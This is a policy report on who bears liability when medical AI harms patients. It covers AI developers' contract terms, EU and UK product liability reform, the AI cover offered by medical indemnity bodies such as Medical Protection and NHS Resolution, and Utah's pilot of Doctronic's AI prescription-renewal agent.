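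Customers also give indemnities. Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer must defend OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's own applications and pay what OpenAI owes as a result. This obligation has no cap. If the clinic built its agent on OpenAI's model and the patient sued both, the clinic could have to pay for OpenAI's lawyers as well as its own. Anthropic requires less of its customers, who must cover claims about the data they put in or about uses that break its rules, but not every claim about a product they have built.

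Few clinics can negotiate better terms. CSIS reports that even large businesses accept liability terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other kind of vendor, because only a few leading models exist. A British clinic that signs Anthropic's standard terms also agrees to settle disputes by arbitration in Dublin under Irish law. The arbitration alone would cost a large part of $60,000.

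Many clinics will buy from a specialist company that has built a medical product on another company's model. This adds a second contract with its own cap on liability. The specialist can recover from the model's developer at most what it paid for the model, so it would take a large risk by promising the clinic much more.

None of this binds the patient, who signed neither contract. He can sue the vendor for the full $2 million if he can prove it was negligent. In England, a clinic that has paid him can ask a court to make the vendor contribute under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. But the Act leaves in force contract terms that limit contribution, so the cap may well reduce what the clinic can recover.

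### Who has to check the output

The same contracts make the customer responsible for catching mistakes. OpenAI's customers are "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate and appropriate for their purpose, and Anthropic's customers must decide where human review is appropriate.

Terms written for medicine go further. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its output and not to rely "primarily or solely" on it in decisions about a patient. Another clause states that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI also makes the user responsible for an agent's actions and for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences".

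Heidi Health's *Heidi Terms of Use* (2026) combine these clauses. Heidi is a scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and the company says 70,000 clinicians use it. Under its standard UK terms, the clinician makes every final medical decision and must review the draft before relying on it. The terms limit Heidi Health's liability over a year to that year's fees. A clinician who uses the product in breach of the terms must also indemnify the company, including for claims by patients, unless the loss comes from the company's own unlawful conduct or wilful misconduct.

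Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to penicillin, the scribe leaves the allergy out of the note, and the doctor signs the note unread. Another doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient nearly dies. The first doctor has probably broken the clause on review. She is liable to the patient, can recover almost nothing from Heidi Health, and may have to reimburse the company if the patient sues it too. Under Heidi Health's *Usage Policy*, users stay responsible even where the product offers tools to help them verify its output.

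There is a reasonable case for terms like these. CSIS argues in the developers' defence that nobody yet has the data to price the risk, and that a company that cannot price its own exposure can hardly take on its customers'. A supplier of a general model also does not know whether a customer will use it to write newsletters or to assess chest pain. If the supplier accepted unlimited liability for injuries, it would have to charge newsletter writers for the risk of medical uses, or ban those uses.

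The other argument is about who could have prevented the error. The doctor in the penicillin case was in the room and heard about the allergy. She could have corrected the note in ten seconds, while the developer could not have known that anything was missing. Many economists would put the loss on the party who can avoid an accident at the lowest cost, whom they call the "cheapest cost avoider". With an AI scribe, that party is often the doctor.

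The argument gets weaker as the software takes over more of the work. A radiologist who checks an AI reading of a scan may miss the same faint shadow the AI missed. When an agent conducts consultations alone, no clinician checks its advice before the patient acts on it, and the clinic bought the agent to save that labour. A duty to verify every answer would then only decide who pays, because the clinic could not fulfil it without giving up the agent. The clinic can still limit which cases the agent handles and read a sample of transcripts, so it is fair to hold the clinic responsible for doing both. It has no comparable control over model mistakes that look like good advice.

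In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot risks. CSIS cites research by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, which found that small and medium-sized businesses carry much of the liability that larger companies pass down.

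### The doctors' complaint

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (June 2026) is the fullest statement of the professionals' side. Medical Protection is the trading name of the Medical Protection Society, the British mutual that excludes autonomous AI from its own cover. The paper warns that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing claims for mistakes that began in software they neither designed nor fully understand. A doctor may face a negligence claim for rejecting AI advice that was right or for following AI advice that was wrong.

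Medical Protection gives two invented cases. In one, a 69-year-old woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin has a short bout of diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system recommends a higher dose, her GP follows it, and a week later she is in intensive care after surgery for a bleed. In the other, AI screens a man's chest X-ray and flags nothing. This reassures the radiologist, who also reports nothing significant, and six months later the man has incurable lung cancer. Medical Protection wants the developers to share liability with the doctors in both cases.

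Both doctors had a chance to catch the mistake. A stomach upset can strengthen the effect of warfarin, so the GP had a reason to question a higher dose, and the radiologist looked at the X-ray himself. The cases are therefore better evidence of how a doctor comes to share the blame than of how a doctor ends up with all of it. Medical Protection has no count of real claims. It says claims take years to arrive and may not reflect the current surge in AI use for some time.

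The legal part of the complaint is stronger. Because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover pure software, the patient has to prove negligence. He may have a claim against both the doctor and the developer, but negligence is easier to prove against the doctor, because the doctor's decision is in the medical notes while the developer's decisions are in its engineering records.

Medical Protection urges the government to pass a law that classes AI systems as products subject to strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. It does not say whether this law should amend the 1987 Act. It expects that such a law would make doctors more willing to use AI and lead developers to make it safer. It says similar rules raised standards in the medicines, aviation and medical device industries, but offers no data. These industries also have strict safety regulators, which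 may explain much of the improvement.

Medical Protection, a mutual that pays claims against doctors, would gain directly if software companies paid some of those claims instead. It is fairly open about this and lists lower claims costs for the NHS and clinicians among the benefits of reform. Its interest is a reason to discount its prediction that doctors could be held "wholly liable", but not its point about the 1987 Act, which lawyers with no stake in the matter also make. The Royal Australasian College of Physicians, which represents physicians but does not insure them, has made a similar complaint. Its *Doctors left exposed as AI outpaces legal protections* (2026) calls for contracts, indemnity and insurance that divide the risk fairly among developers, vendors, employers and clinicians.

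The campaign has so far won sympathy but no legislation. A National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare reported on 11 September 2026. Medical Protection welcomed the report's recognition of the liability sink but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation on product liability law.

### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union has already made the change Medical Protection wants. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, counts software, including standalone AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline would generally have to sue under the older rules.

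The new law imposes strict liability, so a patient need not show that the developer was careless, but he must still show that the product was defective and that the defect injured him. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. This is difficult to show for an AI agent, because the parties can still dispute how good the agent had to be. If an agent misses fewer heart attacks than family doctors do, a court might well find that it was as safe as people are entitled to expect, even though it failed this patient.

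The directive makes proof easier in several situations. According to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*, a court will presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant information, the product breaks mandatory safety requirements, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Medical Protection says a court may also presume the defect, the causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if the patient shows they are at least probable.

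Suppose the agent had mistaken the man's heart attack for reflux at a clinic in France. If the developer refused to hand over its test results on chest pain, the court would presume that the agent was defective, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. If the developer handed over results that showed a known weakness, the man could use them as evidence. In either case he would be better off than in England, where he would have to reconstruct what the developer should have known.

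Under the directive, a developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient. This rule protects the patient's claim, but a clinic that has paid the patient and wants its money back from the developer may still face the cap in its own contract. Medical Protection therefore goes a little too far when it takes the rule to mean that manufacturers can no longer dilute their responsibility through contracts with clinicians and hospitals. A developer sued by the patient could owe the full amount, but if the patient sued the clinic instead, the clinic might recover only a year's fees from the developer.

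Strict liability can also fall on the clinic. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product after sale can be liable alongside the original manufacturer. A clinic that trains a general model on its own records and gives it instructions for conducting consultations may have made a new product. It would then need product liability insurance, which an ordinary malpractice policy may not include.

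The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after the December date, so they will not help people injured by older systems. Developers update AI agents constantly, so a court may have to decide whether an agent launched in 2025 and rebuilt in 2027 counts as a new product.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that member states and the Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. A patient who accuses a clinic of deploying an agent carelessly therefore still depends on each country's ordinary rules of proof, without the new presumptions that apply to claims against the manufacturer.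 This difference should lead some patients to claim against manufacturers even where the clinic was more to blame.

### The British review

The Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, is considering similar reforms. Its *Product liability* consultation, open from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, however a supplier delivers them. It would also let courts presume a defect, unless the producer proves otherwise, in cases with exceptional evidential difficulties.

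The commission would keep the existing defences but adapt them to digital products. One protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. AI developers would use this defence because they often cannot predict how a model will fail. If courts accepted it readily, developers would escape much of the new liability for the strangest mistakes, which a supervising doctor is also least likely to expect.

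Insurers have also asked for reform. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes a sound regime as one that lets them price the risks of new technology. An insurer can work with either strict liability or negligence, but it struggles to set a premium without knowing which will apply to a claim made in 2030. Insurers will have to wait, because the commission does not expect to publish its final recommendations until late 2027 and Parliament would then have to act on them.

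Developers may face strict liability in Northern Ireland before they do in Great Britain. Medical Protection expects the EU directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026, under the post-Brexit arrangements that keep EU product rules in force there. If the same agent then injured a patient in Belfast and another in Liverpool, the Belfast patient could have a strict liability claim against the developer, while the Liverpool patient would have to prove negligence.

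### American statutes

American law on who bears the loss is mostly state law. In California, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault, so a clinic and a developer can still blame each other.

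Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 took opposite approaches. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June, would protect developers from civil claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish details of how its system works and where it fails, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. The idea is that a professional who knows a tool's limits can be held responsible for using it. Under such a law, a doctor who relied on a well-documented tool would be close to the liability sink that Medical Protection describes. The bill would do less for the developer of an agent that treats patients on its own, because no professional would be using the tool.

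In September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law.

### Who buys cover, and who limits the agent

To compare these rules, suppose 500 clinics use the same agent, and each can expect one $2 million claim every five years, or $400,000 a year on average. Each clinic could pay a nurse $50,000 a year to call every patient with chest pain, which would prevent half the injuries. The developer could retrain the model once for $3 million, which would prevent a tenth of the injuries.

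If contracts leave the whole loss with the clinics, each clinic needs cover for all of it and has good reason to hire the nurse, because spending $50,000 saves it $200,000 a year. Neither the clinics nor the developer has much reason to retrain the model. Retraining would save each clinic at most $40,000 a year, far too little for one clinic to pay for it, and the developer gains nothing unless customers can compare error rates and choose models on that basis. An insurer that covered all 500 clinics would save up to $20 million a year, so it could afford to press the developer for a better model or refuse to cover the current one. An insurer that covered only ten would save at most $400,000 and probably wouldn't do either.

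If the law puts the whole loss on the developer, the developer will retrain the model. It will also need cover for claims averaging $200 million a year and will add the cost to its price, so a clinic that used to pay $60,000 might pay $460,000. The clinic's own premium will fall, which gives it less reason to hire the nurse. The developer could make the nurse a condition of the licence, much as OpenAI already forbids customers to use ChatGPT for Healthcare on medical images. It would then be doing an insurer's job and would find it just as hard to check whether anyone makes the calls.

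Splitting the loss equally preserves both incentives. Even if the other side has already acted, the clinic still saves more than it spends on the nurse, and the developer still saves more than it spends on retraining. Medical Protection's proposal would probably lead to a split of this kind, although courts would set the shares case by case. Two insurers would then cover the same injury, and some of the premium would pay for lawyers to argue over the shares.

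All of this assumes that the developer can pay. A start-up with $10 million in the bank is effectively judgment-proof against claims of this size, because it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Once its money and any insurance run out, patients will go back to suing the clinics. A clinic that buys from such a company would be unwise to lower its own policy limit, whatever share of the loss the law assigns to the developer.

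## What do medical indemnity bodies cover when AI takes part in care?

Few medical indemnity bodies have published terms on AI, and the two that give the most detail differ widely in what they cover. The Medical Protection Society, a British mutual, helps its members only while a human makes the decisions. NHS Resolution, which runs the state schemes in England, covers NHS care whether or not AI took part in it, even if staff used a tool that their employer had not approved.

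### Medical Protection's terms

The mutual's terms are in Medical Protection's *New position* (2025), which it issued on 3 December 2025 and last updated on 17 April 2026. The first version, Medical Protection's *New policy* (2025), was the same in substance. "Position" is the better word, because "policy" suggests an insurance contract. The Society's Australian dental arm publishes the same terms in Dental Protection's *New position* (2025) and adds that all the benefits of membership are discretionary. The terms therefore tell a member how Medical Protection expects to use its discretion, but do not bind it. (Dental Protection's Australian members also need an individual policy from the insurer MDA National, which has its own wording.)

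Members can ask for help with a matter arising from AI if the system is not "fully autonomous" and a human remains the decision maker. A system counts as fully autonomous if a clinician "does not maintain oversight or have final decision-making authority".

In ordinary English, someone who does not have oversight or authority has neither, so the exclusion would not apply to a clinician who has either one. A supervising doctor who reads one in fifty of the agent's transcripts, after the patients have left, has some oversight, so the system is arguably not fully autonomous. But no human decided what to tell any of those patients, so she fails the other half of the test. Medical Protection has neither clearly excluded her claim nor promised to help with it.

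The mutual's own doctors describe the test more loosely. White (2025), in *Common medicolegal dilemmas healthcare professionals are facing with the use of AI*, tells members they can ask for help if a human "retains oversight or final decision-making authority". A doctor who reads one transcript in fifty would meet that test. White last updated his article two months before the formal terms came out, but Hitzeroth (2026), in *AI scribing in healthcare*, gave South African members the same wording in July 2026. Much of his passage on indemnity matches White's, so he may have reused it. If Medical Protection refused to help a member, she could cite either article, but she would be appealing to its discretion and not to a contract.

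The most restrictive condition limits AI use to work within the member's specialty or expertise. Suppose a GP who normally refers patients with severe psoriasis to a dermatologist instead follows an AI system's recommendation and prescribes methotrexate, a drug that needs careful monitoring. If the patient's liver fails, Medical Protection will not assist her, even though she made the decision herself. One of the main attractions of medical AI is that it might let generalists do some of a specialist's work, but Medical Protection does not support members who use it that way.

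Members must also comply with national law and guidance on AI. They should have clear policies on using AI, including when to ask for the patient's consent. They must tell Medical Protection about cross-border work, and can get its help only with matters brought in their country of membership. Those who write expert reports for court cases must tell the instructing solicitor if they used AI. A member who uses a robot must be in the same place as the robot and the patient, which rules out remote surgery.

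Besides claims involving autonomous systems, Medical Protection excludes claims for data breaches, although White had earlier promised to consider these case by case. It also excludes the acts of third parties, unless it has agreed otherwise in advance, and product liability claims, including those arising from "failure, defects, or technical limitations" of the AI. The product liability exclusion is in tension with Medical Protection's own complaint that claims over faulty software fall on doctors.

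### NHS Resolution's guidance

NHS Resolution states in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that its schemes cover the full range of clinical services the NHS provides, and that a service does not lose cover because it uses AI. It describes AI as ranging from "assistive" to "autonomous" and excludes neither. It says that AI should support clinical judgement and not replace it, "unless explicitly authorised otherwise". It does not say who can give that authorisation, or that cover depends on it.

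If a hospital doctor pastes a patient's blood results into a chatbot that her trust has banned, and injures the patient by following its advice, the trust can discipline her. The scheme still covers the claim, because she was treating an NHS patient in the course of her employment. But if she wilfully departs from the trust's processes and faces a charge of gross negligence, the schemes will not pay for her criminal defence.

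A Medical Protection member who uses an AI scribe that falls short of NHS standards could be left without help. In June 2025 NHS England told practices not to use such scribes, according to a notice passed on by SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent GPs. Using one anyway would arguably break Medical Protection's condition on national guidance. NHS Resolution's answer on unapproved tools suggests that its own cover would continue.

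The Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, the main hospital scheme, also covers pilots and research if they involve the care of NHS patients by a member trust. It covers private patients if their treatment earns income for the trust, but not if it earns income for the doctor. A surgeon could therefore use the same AI tool on two private patients in the same building and have state cover for only one.

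NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the NHS organisation far more often than the developer, so it advises trusts to make suppliers hold adequate indemnity cover and to agree a clear way of recovering money from them. A trust that accepts the supplier's risk by contract may take on extra liability.

The rest of the advice is about evidence. Trusts should know which tool and version was in use at any time, and keep a log of contracts and permitted uses. They should watch for "drift", a decline in a model's performance over time, and record the thresholds at which they would act. Clinicians should note how they considered an AI output and why they followed or overrode it. NHS Resolution also wants to hear early about any potential claim over avoidable harm from AI, because it has seen few such claims.

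A trust that ignored these steps would apparently keep its cover, since the guidance doesn't make them a condition of payment. But it would have a weaker defence and less chance of recovering money from the supplier.

### The other mutuals

The Medical Defence Union (MDU) is Medical Protection's main British rival. Its benefits are also all discretionary, according to an MDU poster for hospital doctors (2021). The MDU offers members a webinar on AI in healthcare (MDU Journal, 2026), but does not seem to have published terms on when it would refuse to help.

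The Medical and Dental Defence Union of Scotland (MDDUS) has said who it considers responsible when AI takes part in care, but has not turned that view into a rule of cover. In *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, Nazem (2026) writes that if an AI-drafted hospital discharge summary leaves out something important, accountability will rest with the clinician whose name is on the record. In an MDDUS survey of 1,175 doctors, 74% of those who thought digital care could make their work worse cited inaccurate AI-generated advice. The article explains why a member might need help but does not promise that MDDUS will provide it.

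In Canada, *The medico-legal lens on AI use by Canadian physicians* (2024), from the Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), grades AI tools by how much autonomy they have and how badly they could hurt a patient. It rates scribes low on both scales and automated mental health chatbots high on both. For a risky tool, it suggests reducing autonomy by adding a human decision "at one or multiple points in the care pathway". This is more flexible than requiring a human to make every final decision, but it is advice about risk and does not explain when the CMPA would assist its members. The same is true of the CMPA's *AI in medical practice* (2024), a short overview, and *AI Scribes* (2023), which advises doctors to get consent, review every note and avoid contracts that shift all the risk onto them.

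### Australian and American insurers

Australian doctors usually have a contract of insurance. The mutual MIPS tells members that its policy has no specific exclusion for AI scribes, so they are covered on its ordinary terms. MIPS's *Member Handbook* (2026) says the cover comes from a master insurance policy that MIPS holds for its members' benefit. Members can therefore look up the wording, whereas members of a discretionary mutual have to ask.

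Avant, which says it represents more than half of Australia's doctors, warns in *AI scribes* (2024) that its practitioner policy does not cover liability that a doctor takes on by contract beyond what the general law would impose. This exclusion matters to any doctor who signs a software contract. Avant's collection of AI resources offers training and an audit tool for scribes, but no statement about autonomous systems. MDA National's *Top 10 Tips for using AI scribe technology in your consultations* (Cohan, 2026) recommends testing a scribe's output before relying on it.

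The healthcare insurer Tego did not exclude AI in December 2025, but its chief executive, Eric Lowenstein, expected broad exclusions in malpractice policies soon. IT Brief Australia's *Tego plans standalone AI cover as exclusions tighten* (2025) also reports that Tego was considering a separate AI product, so he had a commercial reason to emphasise the gaps in ordinary cover. The law firm Lander & Rogers also expects that exclusions may emerge, and says insurers designed professional indemnity policies for claims about human professional judgement.

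American insurers have said less about their terms than about good practice. In Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025), Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, said that her company had no AI exclusion and would defend and "potentially indemnify" a doctor if AI played a role in a claim. She added that some other insurers were introducing riders (add-on terms) for practices that rely heavily on AI. Some of these riders distinguish between tools approved by the Food and Drug Administration and experimental ones. In Healthcare Brew's *Are doctors liable when AI makes a mistake?*, Jared Kaplan, who runs the malpractice insurer Indigo, said that Indigo might one day charge less to practices whose AI had been shown to reduce errors.

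Most of the published American material concerns AI scribes. The Doctors Company's *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist* deals with consent, privacy and the reliability of notes. MedPro Group suggests a deadline for checking each note, and Curi (2024) tells doctors to read the vendor's liability terms closely.

ProAssurance's *AI in Healthcare* (2025) says there is little reason to keep the audio of a consultation once the doctor has an accurate note, because a patient's lawyers could use any difference between the two. A practice could follow this advice and NHS Resolution's as well. Although NHS Resolution wants more records, it mainly wants them to cover the tool's version and the clinician's reasons. Deletion would not suit an agent that sees patients without a clinician, because the transcript may then be the only account of what happened.

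The table compares the published positions. "Not found" means no public statement on the point is readily available, though a body's full policy wording may still settle it.

| Body | Assisted use | Scribes | Autonomous use | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Protection | Discretionary help if a human decides | Same | Excluded | Own specialty; local law and guidance; AI policies |
| NHS Resolution | Covers NHS care | Covers NHS care, even with unapproved tools | No exclusion; expects explicit authorisation | Usual scheme terms; no defence of gross negligence charges |
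| MDU | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| MDDUS | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| CMPA | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only: add human decisions | Not found |
| Avant | Not found | Advice only: treat output as a draft | Not found | No cover for extra liability accepted by contract |
| MIPS | Not found | Covers | Not found | Ordinary policy terms |
| MDA National | Not found | Advice only | Not found | Not found |
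| Tego | No AI exclusion in December 2025 | No AI exclusion in December 2025 | No AI exclusion, but cover uncertain | Not found |
| The Doctors Company | No AI exclusion in October 2025 | No AI exclusion; advice on use | Not found | Not found |
| ProAssurance, MedPro Group and Curi | Not found | Advice only | Not found | Not found |

### A scribe

The doctor in the earlier example signed a scribe's note without reading it, and so missed that it left out a penicillin allergy. A human still had the final decision, because she could have corrected the note. Her carelessness is no reason to refuse her help, since professional indemnity is meant for careless mistakes. Medical Protection's terms allow it to help her, NHS Resolution would cover the claim if she was treating an NHS patient, and MIPS would cover it on its ordinary terms.

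Her position is worse if the scribe company also demands money from her, as Heidi Health's terms can allow. Avant would not pay that money if she owed it only because of the contract, even if it covered everything she owed her patient. White tells members to be cautious about agreeing to indemnify a supplier, and The Medical Republic's *AI scribes require careful implementation and oversight* advises MIPS members to see a lawyer before they sign.

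### A diagnostic suggestion

A GP photographs a mole, and an AI system classifies it as harmless. She examines it, agrees and sends the patient home, but the mole is a melanoma. She made the decision within her own field, so the case meets Medical Protection's main test.

The mutual probably does not mean its exclusion for "technical limitations" to cover most claims about bad AI advice, though it could be read that way because almost any wrong suggestion comes from some limitation of the software. The phrase is part of the exclusion of product liability, and White explains that members can get help with a negligence claim if it concerns their own judgement or actions. The patient is suing the GP for accepting the suggestion, which was the GP's own judgement.

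Medical Protection excludes the design, building and distribution of AI systems, so a doctor who made the tool herself may not be covered. A GP who sets up a skin-cancer assistant on a general model and shares it with her partners may have done all three, even if she thinks she has only saved a set of instructions.

If the GP was seeing an NHS patient, she would have the usual state cover. NHS Resolution would want a record of why she agreed with the system, and would ask whether she had ignored any known weakness in it, such as poor performance on dark skin. Both would help determine whether she was negligent, and so whether the scheme has to pay the patient.

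### Orders signed in batches

Suppose that an agent reviews patients' records, messages them about their symptoms and drafts prescriptions and test orders. Nothing goes out until a doctor signs it. At six o'clock she has 200 drafts waiting, and she signs them fifty at a time in under twenty minutes, less than six seconds per patient. She opens only the few that the agent has flagged. One of the drafts she signs without opening is for a drug that interacts dangerously with something the patient already takes.

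On paper she had final authority over every order, since she could have rejected any of them. On that reading the agent was not fully autonomous, and Medical Protection could help. But Medical Protection also requires that AI support clinical judgement without replacing it, and she exercised no judgement about this patient. White's requirement that the claim concern the member's "own clinical judgement or actions" does not settle the matter either, because signing was an action even if it involved no judgement.

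Medical Protection could reasonably take either view, and its terms don't specify how much a doctor must read. GPs signed piles of repeat prescriptions long before they had AI, so the speed alone can't be the test. It might matter more whether she had a sound reason to trust the unflagged drafts, such as a check of several hundred earlier ones. White comes closest to this case when he discusses software that files normal test results without a clinician. In his example, a patient has blood in the urine but a normal laboratory sample, so infection doesn't explain the blood and someone still needs to investigate. He tells practices to consider whether such filing is safe, but doesn't say whether the mutual would help after a mistake.

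Australian doctors face a similar uncertainty. In *When AI enters your practice*, Baird, a claims manager at Avant, writes that it is not yet clearly settled whether a doctor who receives an AI summary of a patient's answers is responsible for reading the original answers. This question is more about negligence than cover. An insurer without an AI exclusion, such as The Doctors Company, has less reason to ask whether the doctor really made the decision. If she signed carelessly and the patient was harmed as a result, she faces an ordinary malpractice claim.

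If the same doctor worked in a trust, NHS Resolution's schemes would cover her, but the claim would be hard to defend because she would have no record of how she had considered the draft she signed. If the patient died and the police treated the signing as gross negligence, she would have to look elsewhere for help with her criminal defence. If she turned to Medical Protection, its help would again depend on whether the agent was fully autonomous, because the exclusion applies to "matters", a word broad enough to include investigations and prosecutions as well as claims for damages.

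### An agent that treats alone

In the last case, the agent mistook the man's heart attack for acid reflux. If no doctor oversees the agent, this is the clearest example of what Medical Protection excludes. If a doctor reads a sample of transcripts, that may be enough oversight to avoid the exclusion, but a human still did not make the decision.

White notes that a doctor's individual membership does not extend to the practice she works for, so even a sympathetic reading of it would leave the clinic without cover. Since the patient's best claim is probably against the clinic as an organisation, help for the doctor would not pay most of what he is owed. The clinic would need a policy in its own name that covers the agent, like the one held by Doctronic, an American company whose AI renews prescriptions.

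A general malpractice policy with no AI exclusion might still not cover a claim involving AI. In IT Brief Australia's *Tego warns of AI monoculture risk in healthcare insurance* (2026), Lowenstein imagines a hospital whose triage tool underrates chest pain in older women. The malpractice insurer says that the AI "made the call, not a clinician", the cyber insurer says that nobody broke into the network, and the vendor's errors and omissions policy excludes bodily injury. He gives no case in which an insurer has succeeded with one of these arguments, but they show why a policy that doesn't mention AI offers less assurance here than in the first three cases. With a scribe or a batch of orders, the insurer already covers a doctor whose conduct the patient can criticise, but when the agent acts alone, the policyholder has to show that the policy covers a consultation no professional held.

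An NHS trust has a better argument for cover, because NHS Resolution covers services the NHS provides, and a consultation by a trust's agent is one of them. The remaining doubt comes from the phrase "unless explicitly authorised otherwise", since a trust that launched the agent without any authorisation would be acting against the guidance. NHS Resolution still covers individual staff who use unapproved tools, so it would be odd to refuse cover to a trust that did the same, but it has not addressed that situation directly.

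### What the terms leave a clinician and a trust free to do

Medical Protection's terms largely determine how a self-employed doctor with no other cover can use AI. She can use a scribe or a diagnostic tool within her specialty, but she cannot safely let an agent finish consultations alone, because she would risk her savings and perhaps her licence. Medical Protection invites members who want to go beyond its position to contact its membership team, so she could ask for written agreement before the agent starts. She could also look for another insurer, but Lowenstein counted only about seven specialist AI liability products worldwide in June 2026, most of them at Lloyd's of London.

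Medical Protection's terms give much less detail about how a doctor should supervise an AI agent that she is allowed to use. A doctor who reads every draft and one who signs drafts in batches can both say that a human decided, but they will find out whether Medical Protection agrees only after a patient is hurt. Even if it does agree, signing in batches may not protect patients.

Medical device regulation, data protection law and its own budget limit what a trust can do with AI, but its indemnity cover hardly does. However, a trust needs doctors willing to supervise its AI agents, and those doctors may rely on a mutual when the General Medical Council investigates them. A consultant whose mutual excludes autonomous AI has a good reason to refuse to supervise the agents, even though the state would pay every patient's claim.

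## What part did insurance play where AI was allowed to practise?

In January 2026 Utah launched a programme that lets an AI agent take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. The agent comes from Doctronic, a company that also sells video appointments with doctors and says it has malpractice insurance for the agent. The state publishes its agreements with such companies, and the documents show a good deal of work by state officials and the company but almost no sign that an insurer shaped what the agent may do.

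### Doctronic's agreement with Utah

A Utah resident whose blood pressure tablets are running out can ask Doctronic for more instead of calling his doctor. He proves his identity and photographs the bottle. Doctronic's AI agent checks the prescription against a national database of pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in his health. If his answers fit the guidelines, the agent sends his pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal marked as coming from an AI. If they suggest a complication, it refers him to a doctor. The pharmacist can also refer him to one.

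The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025, for a 12-month term. The agent may renew prescriptions only for drugs on an agreed list of about 190. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

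Doctors do less of the checking as the pilot goes on. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards, when the patient may already be taking the drug. After that, they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, described a different plan to Fortune (2026), in which doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine and then a random 10%. Counting by category would make the period of full review much longer.

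Only licensed professionals may normally prescribe, so the state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice while the company keeps to the agreement. The promise also covers the doctor named on a renewal. She can rely on the agent without risking discipline, as long as she only lends her name and has no direct contact with the patient or another health professional. If she phones the pharmacist about a doubtful renewal, she apparently loses this protection and must meet the usual professional standards.

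The state gave up only its own enforcement powers. A patient whom the agent harms can still sue Doctronic, and could presumably sue the named doctor too. The doctor therefore needs malpractice cover for prescriptions she may never have seen, and Medical Protection, for one, would not support such work. Doctronic also agreed to hold the state harmless, so if the patient sued the Office too, the company would have to pay.

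### A malpractice policy for an AI

According to Fortune, Doctronic has "a unique malpractice insurance policy covering the AI", which ensures the agent is held to the same legal standards as a doctor. The insurer's name, the policy limit and any conditions do not seem to be public. It is also unclear whether the policy protects the company, its doctors or both.

Only a court can decide what Doctronic owes a patient, so an insurance policy can't hold anyone to a legal standard. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts had not worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. If a court held only the named doctor liable, a policy that covered only the company would pay the company's lawyers but would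 not compensate the patient.

Doctronic's agreement requires the company to have the "financial resources" to use its technology responsibly, but no clause requires insurance. State officials may still have read the company's insurance policy. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, an undated guide for healthcare applicants, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks for a copy of the applicant's policy before it settles the final terms. The guide sets no minimum limit, so an applicant with $100,000 of cover could comply, although officials could object to the amount. Kansas, by contrast, sets a minimum for most of its human providers.

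Doctronic proposed the three phases of review to the state, and clinicians whom the state consulted then had several riskier drugs removed from the list before the launch. An insurer may still have influenced the pilot in private. For example, an underwriter could well have asked Doctronic for the review phases. If an insurer asked for anything more, neither side has mentioned it.

Doctronic's published evidence would not have helped an underwriter much. Fortune repeated the company's figure that its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure is for treatment plans, and it comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations that Doctronic's two founders co-wrote. The system's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. The study is weak evidence about how safely the system renews prescriptions, because urgent-care patients usually arrive with a new complaint,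 while the danger in a renewal is more often a change the patient has not noticed, such as failing kidneys.

### The small print

While Doctronic was advertising its malpractice policy, its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that no doctor-patient relationship existed. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater.

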